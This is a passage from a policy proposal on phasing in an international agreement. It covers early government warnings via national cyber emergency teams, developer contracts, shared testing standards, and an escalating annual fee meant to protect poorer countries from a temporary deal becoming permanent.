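Delay is easier to deal with, because governments can start sending warnings before they agree on every clause. They could begin with the first four rows of clause 2, the patches in clause 5 and the protections in clause 6, using the national teams that already handle cyber emergencies. Developers could sign the standard contract before the governments finish negotiating. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards for outside testing to reduce the time that evaluators and developers spend negotiating terms, which would help with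 the later stages.

Poorer countries might fear that a temporary deal would become permanent once richer ones had what they wanted, which could leave poorer countries with warnings but no help in acting on them. One safeguard would be to start charging developers the annual fee at once and double it after two years if governments had not agreed on tools and testing help. Developers would object to paying for governments' delays, but they would also have a strong reason to press their own governments to reach an agreement.
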